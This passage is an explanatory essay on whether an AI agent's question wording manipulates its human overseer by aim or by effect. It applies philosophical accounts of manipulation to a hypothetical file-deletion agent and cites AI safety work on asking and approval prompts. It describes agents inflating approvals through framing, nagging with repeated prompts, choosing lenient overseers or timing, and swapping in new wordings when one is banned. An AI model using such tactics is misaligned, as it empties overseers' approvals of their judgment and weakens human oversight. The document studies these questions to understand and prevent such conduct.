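# Does an AI system's question manipulate by its aim or by its effect?

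## How the wording of an AI system's question can change the answer

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act on someone's behalf, such as by running code, editing documents, sending messages or deleting files. Agents often stop mid-task to ask a person a question. An agent that does this is called an *asking agent* here, and the person whose answer decides what it does next is called the *overseer*. Every question has to be worded somehow, and the wording can change the answer even when the facts stay the same. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about when this influence is manipulation. Some judge it by the questioner's aim, and others by its effect on the person who answered.

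### Why agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stopped work, based on a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). The agent also stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Most of the other stops were for test results or missing credentials. A Claude model classified the reasons, so the percentages are rough.

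Requests are often vague because people leave things out when they delegate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is programming a checkout and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. An agent can sometimes find these details in old records, but otherwise it has to ask.

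An AI system may also ask a question because a mistake would be permanent. Nearly all of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error, so an algorithm can try everything and learn from its failures. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. Their agent asks a human mentor for help whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation. They prove that, under standard assumptions, its average performance approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

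Deleting files can be as final as a crash. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, from September 2026, Claude Code allegedly did this to a developer's files. Such actions are a small part of what agents do, since only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls that Anthropic sampled looked irreversible.

An agent may also simply ask for permission. It pauses before an action with outside consequences, and a person approves or refuses. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this the most common and simplest safeguard, and say that most of the human judgment in an agent's work happens at that prompt. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) based their permission decisions on the scope and risk of the action, the task and the environment. How closely they watched the agent also depended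 on trust, time and fatigue.

### Why the answer has to be the overseer's own

Asking makes an agent safer only if the answer carries information about what the overseer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, make this exact. A robot has a plan whose value to a human is *U*, and it does not know *U*. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell the human the plan and wait. A rational human lets the plan go ahead when *U* is at least 0 and presses the off switch otherwise. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its next best move, is then

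Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · Pr(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · Pr(*U* < 0) }.

Asking the human is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching off, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. Acting at once yields 0 on average, and switching off yields 0. Asking yields 5 on average, because the human stops the plan if it is bad and allows it if it is good.

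Suppose the human says yes with some fixed probability *p*, whatever the plan is worth. Asking then yields *p* times the average value of *U*, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. In the example, the gain from asking drops from 5 to 0. A question whose wording alone settles the answer would put the robot in the same position, because it would learn nothing from a yes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore base the case for deferring on both the robot's uncertainty about the human's preferences and the human's ability to choose in line with them. They remark that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

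Another safety guarantee depends even more on the human. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case among the models of the world it finds most probable, and sometimes lets a mentor choose the action instead. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designer likes, never be the first to cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The mentor could still cause such an event, so the theorem would hold even if the phrasing of the agent's request led the mentor to pick a disastrous action.

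None of this mathematics accounts for how a question is worded. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, a query is a variable equal to 1 if the agent asks and 0 if it does not, and a query always reveals what the mentor would do. Wang and colleagues assume that the human's answers are correct. These simplifications are reasonable for working out when to ask.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their goal from people while already pursuing it. In their running example, a child will take up whichever career a parent recommends. The mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, and the child's reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. A child who maximises reward therefore asks the mother. The child learns nothing about which career is right, and in effect picks the career by choosing which parent to ask.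 Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's behaviour can shift which goal it should expect to learn. They call it *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot alter.

The structure is the same if we replace the two parents with one parent and two wordings of the same question. Armstrong and colleagues also note that an agent might exploit human biases "even accidentally".

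### Framing effects

The most relevant bias here is the *framing effect*, a change in someone's choice caused by wording or order when the facts conveyed stay the same. In the standard example, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. The two statements are equivalent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports some evidence that patients choose the operation more often when they hear the first. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* cites work on newborn intensive care which holds that the order of information may also affect both parents and clinicians.

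In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 would be alive after the treatment, after one year and after five years. The figures were 90, 68 and 34 for surgery and 100, 77 and 22 for radiation. Others read the same results as deaths, such as 10 during surgery and 0 during radiation. In the survival version 75% chose surgery, compared with 58% in the mortality version, and the physicians shifted as the other groups did. McNeil and colleagues attributed the shift to the risk of dying during treatment, which feels larger as a rise from 0 deaths to 10 than as a drop from 100 survivors to 90.

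That explanation may be incomplete. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a much bigger gap: 81.3% chose surgery in the survival version and 20.0% in the mortality version. But several students in the mortality version had added up the running totals, got 108 deaths among 100 patients, and concluded that surgery killed more people than it does. When Macchi and Zulato listed the deaths separately for each period (10, then 22, then 34), the framing effect disappeared. Two texts can give equivalent information and still leave readers believing different things. The wording has then misinformed some readers as well as swayed them, so a clean example of a framing effect needs figures that nobody can misread.

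The wording of an AI agent's approval prompts could make a large difference, since people often approve actions they should refuse. In one condition of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided on an agent's actions as they came up and approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that the prompts showed them (40.3%).

Hossain and colleagues varied the prompt itself in a study where 80 people made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's own instructions. People approved 55.0% of these forbidden requests with a conventional prompt, which briefly described the next step. They approved 32.5% with a full chronological log of what the agent had done, and 24.2% when the same facts were arranged around the consequence of the action. Most of that improvement came from extra facts rather than framing, so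 the information an overseer sees clearly matters a good deal. Only the last two prompts contained the same facts, and the adjusted difference between them was 7.9 percentage points with an interval that includes zero, so it remains unclear whether arrangement alone changed anyone's answer in this study.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

To influence someone is to change what they believe, want or do. *Rational persuasion* uses honest arguments to bring the person to hold a new view as their own, as when a surgeon explains that more patients are alive five years after surgery than after radiation. *Coercion* changes the person's options, typically through a threat that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist, as when a surgeon refuses all further treatment unless the patient signs. *Manipulation* is usually distinguished from both. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the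 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that it leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But some influence that is neither argument nor threat isn't manipulation either. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make a better impression than the clothes justify, and few people would call that manipulative. Philosophers have not settled the harder case of a surgeon who says "90% survive" because it gets more signatures.

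Experts who study AI have not settled this either. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They call the line between this and rational persuasion "contentious" in practice, because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Their definition mentions a goal, which suggests that someone must have an aim. But a few paragraphs later they write that AI-generated content may have unintended manipulative effects, and give the example of companion apps that developers optimised for engagement and that foster psychological dependence.

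### The archive example

A simple case keeps the disagreement in view. All its numbers are invented. An agent is clearing a company's storage and has found a large batch of old archives. Deletion is permanent, so it needs an overseer's approval. It can ask in either of two ways:

- **A:** "97% of these archives will never be needed. Delete them?"
- **B:** "3% of these archives will be needed. Delete them?"

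The two questions state the same fact and, unlike the lung-cancer figures, contain no arithmetic that could mislead. Suppose we know how each of 100 overseers would respond to A, to B, and after a full briefing with enough time to think.

| Situation | Overseers in favour of deletion, out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks A | 70 approve | 70 deletions |
| The agent asks B | 50 approve | 50 deletions |
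| The agent asks nothing | No one decides | No deletions |
| Full briefing | 40 would endorse it | The benchmark for the other rows |

Switching from wording B to wording A raises approvals from 50 to 70. Only 40 overseers would endorse the deletion after a full briefing, so at least 30 of those who approve under A, and at least 10 of those who approve under B, are agreeing to something they would reject if fully briefed. B does better by this measure, but it is not a neutral baseline. Not asking also has a downside, because the 40 overseers who would have wanted the archives deleted still have them. An agent that does ask has to use some wording, and some writers treat this as an excuse for whatever wording it uses.

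The agent may have compared the two questions, predicted that A would get more approvals, and asked A for that reason. Or the storage software may have reported the share of unneeded archives as 97%, and the agent may have copied that figure into its question without comparing or predicting anything. The second case is an *unaimed framing effect*, an effect that the questioner did not choose the wording to produce. An overseer could not tell the two cases apart, because the same question appears on the screen, the same 70 people approve, and the same archives disappear. The dispute is over whether A manipulates those people in the first case, the second, or both.

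## Manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical definitions of manipulation fall into three families, which describe it as influence that bypasses a person's reason, tricks them, or puts pressure on them. Whether a storage agent manipulates anyone by copying wording A from its software also depends on whether someone must have meant the influence to work that way. On an *intent-based account*, influence is manipulation only if the influencer has a certain aim, while on an *effect-based account*, what it does to the person makes it manipulation, whatever the aim. All three families allow both readings, and sometimes a single word in a definition determines which one applies.

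### Bypassing reason

Taken literally, bypassing reason means getting someone to act without any deliberation. The usual example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice makes viewers want a Coke. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) recounts a thought experiment in which a dean hires psychologists to brainwash a professor into working harder. Few everyday tactics work this way. In another of Gorin's cases, a sceptical politician quotes Scripture to attract religious voters. The plan works only because the voters reason from what they hear to the conclusion that he is like them, and vote for him. The overseer also deliberates when given wording A, reading the figure and understanding it before deciding. If manipulation had to bypass deliberation altogether, A would not be manipulative even when the agent had calculated its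 effect.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a less demanding definition. They write that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the person is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Framing effects fit this definition well. An overseer who gets wording A can convert 97% into 3% in a second, but will find it much harder to notice that wording B would have led to a different answer, because each overseer sees only one of the two questions.

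Whether hidden influence needs an aim depends on how the definition is worded. In Alan Strudler's version, the manipulator changes what someone does through a series of steps that have "the desired effect" only as long as the person does not know about them. Somebody must desire the effect, so a copied figure does not qualify. Without the word "desired", only the overseer's awareness matters, and that is the same whether the agent calculated or copied the figure, so both cases would count.

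The main difficulty for this view is that manipulation can be open. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are standard examples of manipulation, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, points out that they can work even when the target knows what is happening. Some philosophers reply that the hidden part is the intention. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that make their intentions deniable. Both versions require an aim, since a questioner without one has no intention to hide. They also don't remove the difficulty, because when a teenager nags for a new phone, the parents know what the teenager wants.

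Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation perverts how a person reaches decisions suggests a wider test that counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. Wordings A and B state the same fact and so give the same reason for deleting the archives. A gets 70 approvals and B gets 50, so the 20 extra approvals must come from something other than a better reason. But plenty of non-rational influence seems innocent. For example, graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even for smokers who learn nothing new from them. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds that "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a cynical remark depending on its delivery. Delivery influences listeners without giving them a reason, so a strict version of the test would count all language as manipulative.

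This test would likewise condemn both wordings in the archives case, because B also works partly through emphasis, and the agent would be left with nothing it could ask. Widening "reason" to include fitting emotions would excuse the health warnings. But we would then need to know which emotional appeals are fitting, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

Jason Hanna and Moti Gorin focus instead on harm to the person's deliberation. Hanna describes at least some manipulation as "the intentional use of nonrational means of influence" that makes deliberation worse. Gorin describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". One of Gorin's cases closely resembles wording A. Dr. Rasmussin has a 90-year-old patient with at most six months to live, who demands an expensive and scarce treatment for a minor ailment. He has already decided not to provide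 it but does not want to hurt her by saying so, so he tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it.

Rasmussin used an existing weakness in his patient's reasoning, without frightening or confusing her. Gorin argues that this still kept her reasoning from working properly, because she wants every possible chance of better health and would have insisted on the treatment under the other wording. An agent that picks A for its extra approvals does much the same to its overseers. If we delete "intentional" and "deliberately" from the two definitions, an agent that merely copied A also counts as doing this, since in both cases at least 30 overseers approve something they would reject after a full briefing.

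It is less clear which reasons the person should be tracking. Rasmussin's patient made a mistake by her own values, but she may have reached the right answer if the standard is fairness to other patients. The archive example avoids this problem only by stipulating what each overseer would say after a full briefing.

Gorin also denies that manipulation has to damage anyone's reasoning. In his case *Trust Me*, someone plans to tell an enormous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving the victim only sound advice and true, checkable statements. The planner then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. The victim reasoned well throughout, but Gorin still calls this manipulation. An honest friend could have given the same advice, so the only difference is the plan. Philosophers who think that manipulation requires an aim rely heavily on examples like this.

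A fuller definition by Gorin, which Cohen quotes, covers both the doctor and the liar. The influencer must act deliberately and without coercion, and at least one of four further conditions must hold:

1. The influencer believes that the person lacks sufficient reason to do the thing.
2. The influencer believes that the person has sufficient reason, but this is not what motivates the influencer.
3. That reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless gets the person to act for a different one.
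4. The influencer exploits a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons.

Gorin puts framing effects under the fourth condition. Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder meets it as well.

Cohen also thinks people can apply the conditions only if they already have a sense of what manipulation is. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet useful people there, while hoping she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation in this. Now suppose Dina is attracted to David, and he knows this and approaches her with the same advice. Cohen thinks this version is manipulative, partly because David started the conversation, a factor that isn't part of Gorin's definition. An asking agent always starts the conversation, so if Cohen is right, its motives deserve more scrutiny than those of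 a system that only answers questions.

### Trickery

The second family models manipulation on deception. Robert Goodin describes manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against what the other person would otherwise have wanted. Wording A contains no false statement, so it fits better under the broader idea of trickery that Noggle developed in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). On that account, acting manipulatively means trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall further short of certain ideals.

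Noggle compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers and describes how each should be set. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it if and only if it is relevant to the situation. A desire should match the person's own view of what there is most reason to do. An emotion should suit the circumstances and make facts stand out in proportion to their importance. Manipulators can move the levers with lies, loaded language, leading questions and true but irrelevant statements.

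In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. When it is Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks until she gives in. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so she acquires no false belief, but his sulking makes her give his preference more weight than it deserves.

On this approach, wording A is trickery only if it leaves some mental state of the overseer faulty, and there are three candidates:

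- *Belief.* Some overseers may take "97% will never be needed" to mean that deletion is practically free of risk. They would then have a false belief, as did the students in Milan who added up running totals of deaths.
- *Attention.* A directs overseers to the archives that nobody will miss, while the cost of a mistake lies entirely in the other 3%. An overseer could believe nothing false and still be looking at the wrong part of the problem.
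- *Weight.* An overseer may have the 3% clearly in mind and still count it for less than B would have led them to. This is Gretel's mistake, and McNeil and colleagues explained their lung-cancer results in a similar way.

The approval figures alone cannot show which of these happened. Someone would have to ask the overseers what they believed and what they had considered. The remedy also depends on the answer, because a clearer sentence could correct a false belief but might do little if the overseers gave a consideration the wrong weight.

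Cohen doubts that following what stands out is a fault. The dispute is about a cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level so that more people will take it. Noggle has argued that making an irrelevant fact more salient is a form of trickery. Cohen replies that any creature with limited attention has to rely on what is in front of it, and that a customer with a short lunch break does nothing wrong by taking the nearest decent food. This reply is convincing for salad but weaker for permanent deletion, where a few more seconds of thought are a small burden compared with losing a file the company needs.

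Claudia Mills gives another trickery account, in which a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good", and cares only whether a reason works. Gorin sees a tension between these two conditions, since someone who cares only about what works will offer good reasons whenever those work better. Wording A illustrates his point. It's true that 97% of the archives will never be needed, and this is a relevant reason to delete them, so it's hard to call it a bad reason in disguise, even if the agent chose it purely for its results.

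Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's interest. Noggle's definition requires an attempt, but Barnhill's describes only the influence's effect, so it can apply to a copied question. The self-interest condition is awkward for agents that ask their overseers questions. If an overseer approved the wrong deletion, the company would bear the loss and the overseer might lose nothing.

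### Who decides whether a mental state is faulty

If manipulation involves faulty mental states, some standard has to determine which states are faulty. In 1996, Noggle considered an objective standard, the standard of the person being influenced, and the influencer's own. He chose the influencer's, partly by analogy with lying. Someone who asserts what they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and someone who sincerely repeats a falsehood is not. He also argued that under any other standard, people would often manipulate without knowing it, and he saw little sense in forbidding people from doing something they cannot tell they are doing.

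Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, because the racist believes the fear is appropriate. The racist can still be blamed for racism. By his account, a child who sulks in the honest belief that everyone owes them attention isn't manipulating either. Gorin objects that Noggle's account overlooks paternalistic manipulation, where the influencer thinks the result is good for the person being influenced.

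Hanna and Cass Sunstein prefer to ask whether the state or reason is actually faulty. Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

Suppose a human administrator, who undoubtedly has opinions, puts wording A to the overseers. Suppose also that wording A plays down the risk too much, as one might suspect when 70 overseers approve but only 40 would after a full briefing. The table shows whether the administrator's question is manipulative under three definitions.

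| Definition | Picks A to win approvals and thinks it plays down the risk too much | Picks A to win approvals and thinks it gives the risk its proper weight | Copies A from the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle's: an attempt to cause a state that the influencer considers faulty | Yes | No | No |
| Hanna's: the intentional use of non-rational means that in fact make deliberation worse | Yes | Yes | No |
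| Hanna's without the word "intentional" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The middle column is probably the most common case, because people who word a question to get a yes often believe that yes is the right answer. It also shows that requiring an aim does not settle whether a question manipulates, since Noggle and Hanna both require one and still disagree about an administrator who chose the wording for its effect. Applying Noggle's standard to an AI agent raises a further problem, because the standard presupposes that the questioner has views about what overseers ought to attend to, which language models may not have.

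### Pressure

The third family places manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best choice and could refuse, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The physician may have planned this, or he may just be bad at hiding his irritation. The patient feels the same pressure either way, so the example does not depend on the physician having an aim. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, however, require an aim, because in their account the manipulator applies pressure "in a deliberate and calculated way".

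Most of these writers claim only that some manipulation is pressure. A stronger claim would be hard to defend, because many manipulative tactics involve no pressure. In Cohen's example, someone mentions their favoured option first because they know that order affects choice. Wording A also involves no pressure, since it makes refusing no harder than agreeing.

The amount of pressure is also a poor guide to where manipulation ends and coercion begins. Cohen imagines a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes, and a rich man who toys with people and offers you a million dollars for your shoes. The offer may be much harder to resist, but we call only the threat coercion.

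Asking repeatedly is different because it can become nagging, a standard example of manipulative pressure. Suppose an overseer refuses to delete the archives, and the agent asks again an hour later and again the next morning. Each refusal brings another interruption until the overseer approves. If a tired overseer has a 10% chance of giving in each time, ten prompts will produce an approval about 65% of the time, even though nobody has offered a better reason. The wording hardly matters, and the same arithmetic would apply to B.

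A second question isn't always nagging. If the disk has filled up since the last refusal, the overseer has a new reason to consider. The hard case is an agent that asks again because of a programming fault, such as failing to record the first refusal. Kligman and Culver would not call this manipulation, because nobody calculated anything. A version of their account that didn't require calculation would, since the burden of refusing is the same either way.

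### One definition or none

Manipulation includes both trickery and pressure, which is puzzling because they are so different. Noggle, in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, proposes that both are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. The argument relies on *akrasia*, which means acting against one's own judgment of what is best. If someone makes an option so attractive, or the alternative so bad, that the option becomes the sensible choice, the person who takes it makes no mistake. Manipulative pressure, by contrast, succeeds only when the person overreacts to it and picks what they themselves consider the worse option, according to Noggle. An example would be an overseer who thinks the archives should stay but approves the deletion to make the prompts stop.

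Noggle defended this "Mistake Account" in a 2025 book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it as the view that manipulation influences people by inducing a mistake. Taken on its own, that summary would also cover a copied question, whereas the earlier paper used the word "attempt".

Cohen denies that pressure always works through mistakes. Suppose your partner wants to go camping and you don't. While you discuss it, your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. You rightly conclude that going is now better than disappointing them. You have made no mistake and nobody has tricked you, but Cohen thinks your partner has clearly manipulated you. Repeated prompts from an AI agent could work the same way. An overseer with a deadline might correctly judge that keeping the archives is not worth another ten interruptions, and approve the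 agent's request for that sensible reason, even though the agent has worn them down.

The disagreement is ongoing. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a September 2026 issue in which Noggle and Cohen respond to each other. Comments from four other philosophers are due in March 2027.

Cohen concludes from such cases that manipulation has no exact definition. It is a *cluster concept*, which means that a set of criteria bears on whether the word applies, but none of them is necessary. The more criteria a case meets, the closer it is to a typical example. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, lists ten:

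- the kind of intention
- the intensity of the intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little influence people expect in that setting

An agent that compares A with B and picks A for the approvals it gets meets many of these criteria. It intends the effect, predicts how overseers will react, and exploits a known bias, and the overseers cannot see any of this. They might expect a sales pitch to sway them, but they don't expect it of a routine maintenance prompt. An agent that copies A lacks the intention and the prediction, but its effect on overseers is just as strong and just as hard to see. On Cohen's view, aim and effect both count but neither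 is strictly required, so the first agent is closer to a typical manipulator than the second, with no sharp line between them.

A developer deciding whether to allow wording A may find an answer that is a matter of degree unhelpful. Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. For the storage agent, the features would include the overseers' unawareness of the effect, the emphasis on the 97%, and the number of times the agent asks. A developer can look into each of these without first deciding what to call it.

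## The case that manipulation requires an aim

Philosophers who define manipulation with words such as "attempt" or "intentional" think that a purpose separates it from other ways people end up misled, but they disagree about what that purpose must be.

### Three possible aims

The least demanding aim that manipulation could require is to influence someone. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes manipulation as an attempt to influence a person's behaviour through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Teachers, salespeople and friends with advice all try to influence people, so this definition distinguishes manipulation from other influence mainly by its means.

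Massimo Renzo's 2025 article *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* requires more, namely that manipulators interfere with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons "in order to induce them to fall short". People fall short if they fail to do what they have reason to do, or if they do it for the wrong reason. His *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021) gives an office example of each. You might exploit a colleague's insecurity to make them oppose an anti-discrimination policy, or get them to support it only because it will impress the boss.

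On Renzo's account, a manipulator creates a gap between the reasons a person seems to have and the reasons they actually have, and then lets the person deliberate. Hitting someone on the head would also stop them from acting on their reasons, but it isn't manipulation, because it makes no use of their ability to decide. Tom Sawyer manipulates his friends by pretending to enjoy painting his aunt's fence, which leads them to decide to spend the afternoon painting it.

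For Belohrad and Whitfield, manipulation requires a hidden or deniable purpose. One of the political examples in *On the concept of political manipulation* (Whitfield, 2022) is a lobbying organisation that prints marketing material resembling utility bills so that people pay attention to it. A hidden purpose matters because people who don't know what someone is after may not think about whether to resist. This account applies well to AI agents that ask users questions, because an approval prompt looks like a neutral request for a decision and can therefore hide a purpose.

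The three aims give different results in simple cases:

| Case | Aims to influence the answer | Aims to make the person fall short | Hides the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague openly argues for deletion and gives good evidence | Yes | No | No |
| A teenager nags for a phone that the parents think unwise | Yes | Yes, if the plan is to wear them down | No |
| An agent picks wording A to get more approvals | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
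| An agent copies wording A from its software | No | No | No |

The "unclear" entry reflects a criticism of intent-based accounts. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators rarely want anyone to reason badly. A cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level wants people to eat it, and any fault in how they choose is a side effect. Klenk directs this criticism at Noggle's early account, but it is also a problem for Renzo's if we read "in order to" strictly. An agent may have learned only that A gets more approvals than B, not why. Its aim is to get approvals, and that aim would be met just as well if every overseer had reasoned perfectly.

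To cover this agent, an intent-based account can therefore require only that the agent chose its wording because that wording gets approvals, whether or not it wanted the overseers to make a mistake. The account also needs some condition on the means, because the colleague who argues openly wants approval too.

### Accident and honest error

In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants a handkerchief belonging to Othello's wife to make Othello think she is unfaithful. Renzo imagines that a maid leaves the handkerchief in the same room by accident. Othello could see the same evidence and draw the same false conclusion, but nobody would say the maid had manipulated him.

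Renzo also has a set of cases in which the effect on the victim stays fixed. Bianca has overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, and she reasonably concludes that she must kill him. Clint is in fact innocent. The versions differ only in where the evidence came from:

- Al, who dislikes Clint, has deliberately misled her.
- Odd lighting in the building has produced an optical illusion.
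- Al sincerely believes that Clint has a bomb, has taken reasonable care over the evidence, and tells her in good faith.

On Renzo's account, only the first case is manipulation, although Bianca believes and does the same thing each time. A definition based only on effects has to treat the three cases alike or add another condition. Requiring the influence to come from a person would exclude the lighting but not the sincere Al.

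The sincere Al was careful, so the example doesn't settle whether someone who passes on an alarming rumour without checking it is being manipulative. Marcia Baron thinks that wanting one's way and being reckless about how one gets it can be enough for manipulation.

The distinction between accident and design also answers a common excuse. An agent has to word its question somehow, so a developer might argue that choosing A is no worse than ending up with it by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door as it closes. Jones could not avoid the accidental bumps, but that does not excuse the deliberate one. Likewise, an agent that knows how many approvals each wording gets does not have to choose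 on that basis, and could instead use the wording overseers understand best.

### Turning someone's judgment to another's ends

Manipulation can seem wrong even when it does no harm. In another example from the encyclopedia, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may have been right to do it, but many people would still think it better if he had found another way. Harm to Tonya can't be the reason, since she is better off.

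Renzo's explanation is that manipulators take over a person's ability to act on reasons and make it serve their own ends. Bianca attacks an innocent man because she takes her duty to protect others seriously, as Al was counting on her to do. In the case where odd lighting misleads her just as badly, nobody is using her. Renzo thinks this explanation also covers Irving, who has made Tonya's welfare his goal but imposes that goal on her instead of leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

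The explanation affects who should bear the resulting harm. Renzo argues that if Clint can save himself by killing either Al or Bianca, he ought to kill Al, because Al owes it to Bianca to bear the harm that results from what he led her to do. In a milder example, someone who manipulates you into buying needlessly expensive insurance owes you the extra cost. But victims of manipulation remain responsible for any further harm they choose to cause. If Bianca could have shot Clint but instead throws a grenade that she knows will also injure a bystander, she is liable to bear the harm involved in protecting the bystander.

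Suppose a vendor deliberately built the storage agent to pick whichever wording gets the most approvals, and the company loses files it needed. By Renzo's reasoning, the vendor should bear that loss before the overseer does. If the overseer also deleted the backups without anyone suggesting it, the overseer would be responsible for that deletion.

Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation undermines autonomy in the way this kind of explanation may suggest. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that they might have chosen the same way if natural events had misled them. Renzo accepts this about Bianca, who is equally capable of deciding, and equally responsible, in all three versions. The versions differ in what Al owes her. This makes Renzo's argument harder to refute but also narrower, because the aim now changes the relationship between Al and Bianca but not the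 quality of her decision.

Sophie Gibert goes further, arguing that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. A company might have a right to receive a balanced account of risks from its own software. Copied wording could infringe that right as easily as calculated wording, so the aim would explain much less of the wrong.

### Predicting the next attempt

A questioner's aim also helps predict what it will do next. The encyclopedia lists ten tactics that Irving might use after failing to persuade Tonya with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag, sulk, or lead her to doubt her own judgment. These tactics have little in common psychologically, but each is a way to get the same result, so if one fails he can try another. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and Klenk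 describes manipulators as choosing whatever method works best.

Suppose the storage agent has four possible wordings. Out of 100 overseers, 70 approve when asked A, 66 when asked the second wording, 61 when asked the third, and 50 when asked B. The developers then ban A. An agent that chooses wordings for their approvals moves to the second wording and gets 66, a loss of 4. An agent that had only copied A receives corrected software, which reports the share of archives that will be needed, so it asks B and gets 50, a loss of 20. If the developers also banned the second wording, the first agent would still get 61.

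Such an agent could change more than its wording. It might ask late on a Friday, or send the request to a more lenient overseer, like the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example who picks which parent to ask. A developer who knows only that A inflates approvals would have no reason to check when it asks or whom.

A run of favourable wordings does not prove an aim, however. If software always reported the larger percentage, an agent that copied its output would ask one flattering question after another. Blocking a wording is a better test, because it shows whether another with the same effect replaces it. But a replacement does not prove humanlike intent either. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests variations of a platform's interface and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, such as purchases. This algorithm would also replace a blocked design with another effective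 one, though it lacks the kind of intent a human might have. The argument from prediction is therefore a reason to look for whatever keeps steering a system towards the same result, which may be less than a conscious purpose.

It also does not settle the definition, because someone could agree that developers need to know what an agent is pursuing and still count a copied A as manipulation.

### True but selected reasons

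An influencer's aim can matter even when everything they say is true and relevant. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives an example in which Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she leaves the facts out so that they won't mislead him.

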